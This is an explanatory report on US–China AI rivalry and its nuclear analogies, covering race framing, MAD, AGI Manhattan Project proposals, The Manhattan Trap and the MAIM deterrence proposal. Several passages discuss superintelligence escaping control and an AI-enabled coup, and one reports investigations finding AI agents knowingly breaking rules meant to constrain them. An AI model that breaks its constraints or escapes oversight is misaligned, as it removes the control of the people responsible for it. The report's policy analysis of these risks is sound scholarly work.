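# US–China competition over advanced AI: what policy papers argue, and how nuclear comparisons are used

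## The rivalry and the terms used to describe it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024, American think tanks, a congressional commission and several AI companies have published papers on what the United States should do if both countries come close to building systems that match people at most intellectual work. Many of these papers borrow concepts from the crash programme that built the first atomic bomb, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the treaties that later limited it. Other papers reject these comparisons, and some reject the idea that the two countries are in a race at all.

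### What the two countries compete over

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide what politicians usually call one AI race into five: to invent the best models, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, to supply other countries with chips, data centres and standards, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both sides should want to avoid. Their more important point is that a country can lead in one of these and trail in another.

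American companies make the most capable AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models lag by several months or more. There is no agreed figure, and in a Brookings podcast two months later, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman put the lead at three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. Chinese labs have meanwhile narrowed the gap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most of them publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model, and that they charge far less than foreign competitors. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models made by the Chinese firm Alibaba.

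Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. The United States tries to protect its advantage in compute with export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it still licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. Chan argued on the podcast that the controls slow Chinese labs for now but also give Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chip supply chain. China has the advantage in electricity, which data centres need in large amounts. Edelman noted that China has more spare capacity on its grid and is adding more.

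In the wider economy, the two countries are competing to put AI to use. DW reported that Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into industry, services, health care and government. Kahl and Mitre judge that China already leads in physical industries, where it installs more industrial robots than any other country. American firms are stronger in software.

Military use is harder to observe. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide and act faster than an opponent. The Pentagon has a similar aim. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an "AI Acceleration Strategy" based on the idea that speed wins, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

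### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A system that could do nearly everything an accountant, a programmer and a paralegal do at their computers would qualify, unlike a chess program. Definitions vary, so two papers that seem to disagree about AGI may be discussing different systems. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the contributors each use their own definition. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, uses the term so broadly that it includes software already on the market.

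*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. It would surpass people in science, engineering and strategy as the program AlphaGo surpassed the best human players at the board game Go. The term has had a second meaning since September 2026, when the Trump administration began using "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. When President Trump calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he is talking about the American AI industry, not claiming that it has built a machine far more capable than people.

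*Race framing* means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins and the other loses. The standard example is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes this framing as "a single finish line and a single victor".

An *arms race* is a narrower term for a build-up of weapons in which each side responds to the other's, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. Whether AI development as a whole fits the term is open to dispute. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators could count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, and the two countries as being in an industrial competition over compute, chip factories and talent. On this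 view, there could still be an arms race in a particular weapon, such as autonomous drones, within a larger contest that is mostly commercial.

A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe, which then responds. For example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and built missile defences. Russia then developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that such defences cannot stop, and Fearon thinks it did so partly out of worry about the American programme. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND volume, expects the dilemma to be worse with AI. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not progress in AI, which is contained in code, data and private computing clusters, and a government that cannot see what its rival has will tend to assume the worst.

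In this debate, *first-mover advantage* means the lasting benefit that the first state to build AGI is supposed to gain over the others. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" lead drives an all-out race. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

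*Deterrence* means keeping a rival from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh its gain. North Korea has a tiny economy and a small population compared with its adversaries, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to attempt. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. In deterrence by denial, a state hardens or hides its assets so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Punishment works badly against covert sabotage because the victim has to know whom to punish.

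### How mutual assured destruction works

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the nuclear condition in which either side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues explains the logic, starting with a point the economist Thomas Schelling made in the 1960s. The weapons introduced in 1945 were more powerful, and they also let a state devastate a country without first defeating its army, which earlier conquerors generally had to do.

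Under this logic, each state spreads its warheads across submarines, moving trucks, bombers and buried stores so that no attacker can be sure of finding them all. The warheads that survive an attack are its second-strike force. No defence can reliably stop that force, because the retaliating side can add decoys, use missiles that change course, or smuggle a bomb into a port. Once both states have such forces, each state's cities are exposed to the other's weapons whatever happens on the battlefield. This condition, called mutual vulnerability, does not require equal arsenals.

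A first strike then stops being worthwhile, because the attacker has to destroy all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once with a plan that nobody can rehearse. If a defender had ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten would be about 60 per cent (0.95^10). That leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine would survive, with enough warheads to destroy many cities. Hardly any war aim would justify that risk. Both governments can make the same calculation, so neither has to hurry to strike before the other does.

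MAD does not make war impossible. Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of escalation. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent, but any bid can lead to actual escalation.

A state could escape from MAD with either a strike that disarms its rival completely or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AGI would supply either, short of something like mass mind control, though he marks several steps in his reasoning as guesses. Karl Mueller, also in the RAND volume, adds that whether or not Fearon is right, what leaders believe may matter as much as what is true, because a government that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it might attack to prevent this. Anyone who likens AI to MAD therefore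 has to find counterparts for three things: forces that survive an attack, retaliation that no defence can stop, and governments on both sides that know this.

### Three claims inside the word "race"

People who say that the United States is in an AI race with China usually assert three things together:

1. Both sides are trying to reach the same goal.
2. Reaching it first brings a lasting advantage.
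3. Going faster is therefore the best policy.

Whether the two countries share a goal depends on their intentions, especially China's. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI and want AI as a tool for the whole economy; on the podcast he called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". If this is correct, American laboratories are pursuing a goal that Beijing is not, though that would not rule out China reaching it. Chan also noted that some founders of Chinese AI companies do talk about AGI, and official plans are imperfect evidence of what a government wants.

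The first country to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage only if it kept its technical lead and used it to gain wealth or power. The United States built the atomic bomb first but lost its monopoly after four years. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks at a tolerable cost to provide such an advantage, and that attempts to turn it into power might sometimes fail. But those who believe in a decisive lead think AI would soon help build better AI, so a gap of months could widen instead of closing.

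Even if both of the other claims hold, the case for speed does not follow from them. Hegseth accepts that case outright. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also wanted to win the race, but he told TIME, in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, that winning is pointless without safety. A country that hurries may finish first with a system it cannot control, or may frighten its rival into hurrying too. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) had already argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would push every country to deploy unsafe systems.

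Belief in a lasting advantage seems to strongly influence how people think the US should respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, one that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises are evidence of how people reason once they hold this belief, but not of whether it is true.

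### What a policy paper can show

Policy papers advise governments, and few of them report experiments, because the arrival of AGI can't be repeated under different conditions. Most stipulate a scenario and reason from it. CNAS openly assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, then applies what it calls "informed speculation". Readers can check whether the conclusions follow from the scenario, but the paper doesn't test the scenario itself.

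Policy advice can depend heavily on assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. In the RAND volume, Kreps places full AGI 15 to 30 years away and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and argues that unbridled speed invites disaster. They differ about much else, but a reader who rejects one of the two timelines has reason to discount some of the advice that comes with it.

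Some authors study the rivalry with formal models or games. RAND researchers have modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived gain from being first and the perceived risks, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out much of the real contest. Such a model is useful, but only for working out what follows from its assumptions. Games add human behaviour. In a session of Intelligence Rising that TIME watched in Paris, 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out the rivalry. The teams raced, neglected safety research and ended with a runaway AI that wiped out humanity. But the organisers had written into the rules their own view that very powerful AI is close and probably dangerous, and they wanted players to leave with a sense of urgency, so the ending is little evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is.

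Authors may also have a stake in their conclusions. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House that the American lead was narrowing and asked for lighter regulation, which would benefit OpenAI. RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI is supported by gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing backers of work on catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings. Such interests do not make an argument wrong, but they are a reason to look harder at the premises its author did not defend.

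By late 2026 the United States was negotiating with China over the dangers of AI while trying to outpace it in developing the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Before the trip, Bessent had warned in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

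## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The most literal use of the nuclear comparison is the proposal that the United States government should lead the development of AGI, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for this at length in June 2024. Five months later, a congressional commission recommended something similar in a few lines.

### Aschenbrenner's version

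In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He compares the way this would happen to the American response to Covid-19, when officials ignored exponential growth for weeks and Congress then spent trillions of dollars almost at once. In his scenario, each generation of AI models would alarm more people until a frightening demonstration, perhaps a system that helps novices make biological weapons, persuaded the government that it could not leave the technology to start-ups. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, Congress would pay for chips and power, and superintelligence would arrive by about 2030.

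Aschenbrenner insists his main claim is a forecast, but he also calls the project "the only sane one" of the available options. Most of his reasons are objections to leaving the work to private companies. He thinks that no private laboratory can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights, and that no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in existence. Competing companies might also rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are building their own successors, because any company that paused alone would risk falling behind. A government that merged their efforts could build a lead over China and use part of that lead for safety work. He admits he is not confident the government would do this well.

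He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than soldiers taking over the laboratories. It might be a joint venture in which AI laboratories and cloud companies work under government contracts.

The urgency of an AGI Manhattan Project depends on AGI being close. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Experts disagree about the timing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but they add that many now expect AGI within a decade. If 2047 is the more accurate date, a crash programme begun in 2027 would probably start before most of the important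 discoveries had been made.

### The Commission's version

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission proposed long-term contracts for private companies and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill the program's orders before lower-rated ones. It gave no specific investment strategy.

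The proposal also left its target unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but also said they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Beating the best people at every task is a much higher bar than matching people in general, and comes close to superintelligence.

The evidence for a race was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's assessment that the two countries are "neck and neck". But that assessment covered a range of important technologies, with each country ahead in some, and does not establish that China had a programme to build AGI. One member of the Commission told Axios (2025) that the United States must be "the first mover", which assumes that moving first would bring a lasting advantage.

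Congress does not have to follow the Commission's recommendations, and there is no sign that it funded the programme. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

The Manhattan Project comparison returned in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His executive order (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025), members of the administration also likened its scale to that of the Apollo programme. The Department of Energy runs the Mission, and the department and its national laboratories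 grew partly out of the Manhattan Project.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes a plan to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research. The Commission wanted the government to acquire AGI, whereas Genesis gives scientists AI tools and could succeed through new materials or better reactors without anyone building AGI. So the order adopts the Commission's comparison and its talk of a race but does not carry out its recommendation.

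### How far the comparison holds

The Manhattan Project and the proposed AGI project differ in the scale and source of their funding. The original project began with almost nothing. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 after months of waiting, and that American officials ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb for most of 1941. By the end of the war, the government had spent about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion to $40 billion today. Aschenbrenner expects spending on AI to reach trillions, including a single trillion-dollar computing cluster that would cost 25 to 33 times as much as the wartime project. Nobody in 1942 would have built an atomic bomb for profit, but investors and customers already pay for AI, so a public programme would add to private spending or redirect it.

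Secrecy would be harder now than during the war, when the government hid the project from most of Congress and even from the vice president. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But he would put researchers through extreme vetting, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. *Situational Awareness* and later proposals treat theft as the central problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that agents of the Chinese Communist Party are already inside. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim. Even if it is wrong, the precedent is not reassuring, because Soviet spies obtained key information from the original project despite its security.

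AI companies sell to hospitals, banks and schoolchildren, whereas the army was the atomic bomb's only customer. A government that took over the companies' best models would have to decide what happened to those customers. Aschenbrenner argues that civilian uses of superintelligence would come later, just as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He concedes that his plan would give private companies a larger role in a weapon of mass destruction than they have ever had.

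The bomb was also a specific device, and after the test in New Mexico in July 1945 everyone involved knew that it worked. There may never be an equivalent test for AGI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI could be more like "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products that each need their own tools and infrastructure as well. Most military technology is like this, and governments protect it without controlling the whole underlying industry. If AGI turns out this way, the government would have no single secret to guard and no obvious point at which to declare the project finished.

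The Americans began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, though Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany had made little progress. Aschenbrenner cannot point to a Chinese crash programme. In Situational Awareness he writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership wakes up to AGI, and says that he does not know its intentions. He bases his argument on China's capacity to compete. He says that China can make adequate chips, could steal the algorithms it lacks, and in a decade added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. The risk of theft is a reason to protect the laboratories, but capacity alone does not show that China is racing to build AGI.

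The comparison works better as an account of how governments behave. In both cases, a few scientists saw the possibility early and officials were slow to believe them. In both, progress came to depend on huge industrial plants as well as ideas, and therefore on scarce physical inputs. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Cold War with most of the world's uranium in Berlin. Today's equivalent of Berlin is Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the most advanced chips.

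### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, the main reply to the proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept its premises. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and put their own survival first. They take both assumptions from the people who want to race, without defending either one, and ask what a rival who shared them would do.

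Such a rival would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, in the hope that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no one to beat.
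- The project might stay hidden, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and people it would need.
- China might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety.

Espionage produces a similar bind. If Chinese spies can get in, China keeps pace. If they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the risk is higher if the racers' premise is true, for two reasons. First, a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be able to defeat its makers. Second, a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, because other states would catch up or intervene if progress were slow. A sudden jump would leave researchers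 very little time to find out whether the methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

The third danger would remain even if the United States won the race and kept control of the system. Whoever commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese army. A coup would become far easier, and the public would have little chance to prevent one if the project were built quickly and in secret.

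### Does the argument work?

The war argument is valid, but it depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and a state seems unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. On this account, the danger of war would be low when a Manhattan Project began and highest as it neared success.

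Losing control of a war-winning system would clearly be a disaster, but the claim that this is also more likely depends on the advantage coming from a sudden jump. Katzke and Futerman allow that a leader might instead pull away gradually, though they think this improbable. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from August 2026 that found AI agents knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. These incidents show that the control problem is real, but they do not show how hard it will become, because the systems involved were far from superintelligent.

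Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of someone using superintelligence to seize power at home is a reason to put the project under government control. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American military from seizing power, and he trusts these more than a company's board. But he notes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would no longer need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president whose project had replaced most military officers, which would weaken the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on, since they depend largely on people who can refuse orders.

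Katzke and Futerman infer from these dangers that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected the other to. Their paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. Suppose Washington thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that China would have a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States held back. Suppose it also thinks that Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as human extinction. Building would then carry a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for waiting, so the United States would build. RAND researchers have since worked through the payoffs of racing and restraint in detail.

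On the example's assumptions, a state should build whenever the risk from its own project is smaller than the risk that its rival will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. Counting the risks of war and of a coup would also reverse it, if together they added more than about ten percentage points to the risk of building. The disagreement is mainly about whether a treaty could lower the chance that the rival builds, and by how much.

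### The answer open to supporters

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would still have faced destruction. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a world with no nuclear weapons, in which the first country to build a few could dominate the rest. If a few months' lead is decisive, a secret programme lasting a few months is enough to break the agreement.

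He therefore argues that the United States should win first and negotiate afterwards. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months at a critical stage to make its systems safe, while a two-month lead would not. Once China saw that it had lost, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

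A serious objection to *The Manhattan Trap* is that a superintelligence project might be hidden from inspectors. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could spot its enormous data centres, but they admit in a footnote that this would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. The paper's warning about preventive strikes also depends on projects being hard to hide. If they can be hidden, the danger of a strike falls, but so does the hope of a reliable treaty.

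But Aschenbrenner's alternative has the same central weakness. During the two-year lead that is meant to give the United States time for safety, China would see defeat coming. He acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous". His deal is meant to prevent a last-ditch attack, but China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be able to break it with impunity. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that concern in the Trump administration.

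*The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong case that a winner-takes-all race would be dangerous for both countries, even the favourite. Its case that they can avoid such a race is weaker. On that question, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium.

Supporters could also escape the trap by giving up the premise of decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman's argument is about superintelligence. They accept that a country might benefit from AGI simply by spreading it through its economy, and they say the United States can keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A version of the Commission's programme that paid for secure data centres and safety research would largely escape the trap. But there would be little case for treating it as an emergency, and so much less reason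 to call it a Manhattan Project.

### The scientists' example

Aschenbrenner illustrates the final part of his chapter with a photograph of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. His last line is "See you in the desert, friends." He means it partly as a call to duty, but earlier in the chapter he warns AI researchers that, like many scientists before them, they wrongly hope to control the future of what they are creating.

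The history of the Manhattan Project supports the warning better than the invitation to join. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the project continued without the threat that had justified it. Oppenheimer helped draft a plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, but it was never adopted. He later argued against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government built that bomb anyway and withdrew his security clearance in 1954. Researchers who joined Aschenbrenner's project would also give up some of their freedom to resign.

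Recent writers have used the comparison to ask how much risk anyone may take on everyone else's behalf. In a paper posted online in January 2025, Katzke and Futerman cited Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the bomb project. Faced with the possibility that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, Compton said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman called this position extreme, and their argument does not depend on it. Later in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recalled the opposite view, expressed in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warned that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

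Rendall and colleagues quoted that warning in October 2026 and also warned that early success in controlling AGI could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done. Daniel Holz, a physicist who helps to set the Doomsday Clock, has also compared AI with the bomb. Compton's colleagues satisfied themselves by calculation before the test that the atmosphere would not burn, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

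## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the danger that China would attack an American superintelligence project as a reason not to start one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the same danger could keep the peace, because a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project and will therefore hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

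### A strategy in three parts

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three other policies. It argues that leaving AI companies and chip sales unrestricted would help terrorists as well as China. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and no state could check whether another was keeping its word. The Manhattan Project proposed by the US–China Commission would invite the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear, because satellites could easily observe it.

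Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would deter superpowers, which can weigh losses against gains. Terrorists are less predictable, so nonproliferation would keep them from getting dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and the chips could carry software that reports their location and disables them if smugglers move them. Companies would guard their model weights and block users who wanted help with weapons.

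Competitiveness means staying strong without seeking a monopoly. "Superintelligence Strategy" puts most weight on making advanced chips outside Taiwan, because a Chinese invasion of the island would cut off the West's supply. The paper reports that China spends as much on its chip industry each year as the United States committed in the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories.

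*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that laboratories protect their weights against well-financed terrorist groups but not against the most capable governments, because MAIM works only if foreign spies can get in. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants laboratories to keep Chinese spies out.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument begins with a state close to building superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to get there through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if these sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up.

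Rival states would notice the project, because it would need enormous data centres and because most AI companies are easy to spy on. They would be alarmed whether or not it seemed likely to work, since they might not survive either its success or its failure. If it succeeded, its owner could develop every later weapon faster than anyone else, perhaps including ways to find nuclear submarines or stop nuclear missiles. If it failed, the AI might escape control and threaten everyone, which *Superintelligence Strategy* argues is the likely result of letting AI improve itself at full speed.

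The authors describe a ladder of measures the rival could then take, starting with espionage and rising through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Building a data centre underground to protect it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

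A leader who understood all this would hold back. That restraint would not require a treaty, only a shared recognition of the situation. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that MAIM already describes the superpowers' current situation.

This last step has the least support. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives reasons to think that rivals would want to sabotage a project and could do so, and then infers that the leader would give up. Its historical examples show that governments consider sabotage and sometimes carry it out, but the prospect of sabotage did not persuade either target to stop. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

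To maintain MAIM, governments would also tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacked a centre that only ran consumer services. They would also agree not to fortify their projects, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The authors hope that, rather than lasting for decades, the standoff would give way to a slow recursion under joint supervision, with an agreement on how to share the benefits.

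### Prevention in place of retaliation

Under MAD, a state may own thousands of warheads and faces retaliation only if it uses them, whereas under MAIM it can be attacked for the AI it is building. A nuclear attack would mean that MAD had failed, but states enforce MAIM's limits by attacking or being ready to attack.

Within the month, RAND published a critical commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which called the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". In early 2026, Mazarr went further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that MAIM inverts MAD, because MAD kept the peace by making a first strike futile, whereas MAIM institutionalises the threat of one.

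In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation. They describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching device and instead compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that rivals who resort to sabotage are defending themselves.

Whoever is right about aggression, the concession means that the long nuclear peace can no longer count as evidence that MAIM would be stable. A diagram in the original paper had set the two side by side and labeled both stable. The comparison with Iran is less reassuring, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 after years of threats and sanctions.

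Rehman and colleagues at RAND also doubted that the threat would deter a determined rival. They pointed out that a government that halts its programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values success at 100 times the project's cost and cares only about the average outcome. If sabotage had a 90 per cent chance of working, the remaining 10 per cent chance of success would still be worth ten times the project's cost. Sabotage would have to work more than 99 per cent of the time to make the project not worthwhile.

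David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, and the threat of delay seems weak compared with the prospect of world dominance. A stronger threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely. He concedes that cautious leaders might avoid a huge investment they expected to lose.

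Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. Each act of interference would warn the rival, push it towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it still refused to negotiate, the refusal would make its intentions clear. They do not believe a state would keep racing in the face of such a response. But most of these benefits come from slowing a race that continues under repeated attack, which is much less than the stalemate the original paper describes.

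### MAD and MAIM, condition by condition

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful. They say that MAD has survived even though events often strained its assumptions, and that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. Still, any deterrent requires the other side to believe that the threatened response will happen and will succeed. The table covers five conditions relevant to that belief.

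| Condition | Under MAD | Under MAIM | Argued or assumed in *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the forbidden act | Radar and satellites detect missile launches | Spies and satellites must detect a bid for superintelligence | Argued for access to companies and data centres; assumed for judging how close a project is |
| There is a clear red line | A nuclear attack | A "destabilizing" project, above all fully automated AI research | Mostly assumed; states would settle the threshold later |
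| The threatened act would succeed | Enough warheads would get through | Sabotage must stop the project | Argued at length |
| The threat survives a first move | Submarines and other hidden forces remain | Rivals must act before the leader can block them | Assumed |
| States can contain escalation | Doubtful once anyone uses a nuclear weapon, which is part of the deterrent | Sabotage must not grow into war | Argued, if states agree on thresholds and inspections |

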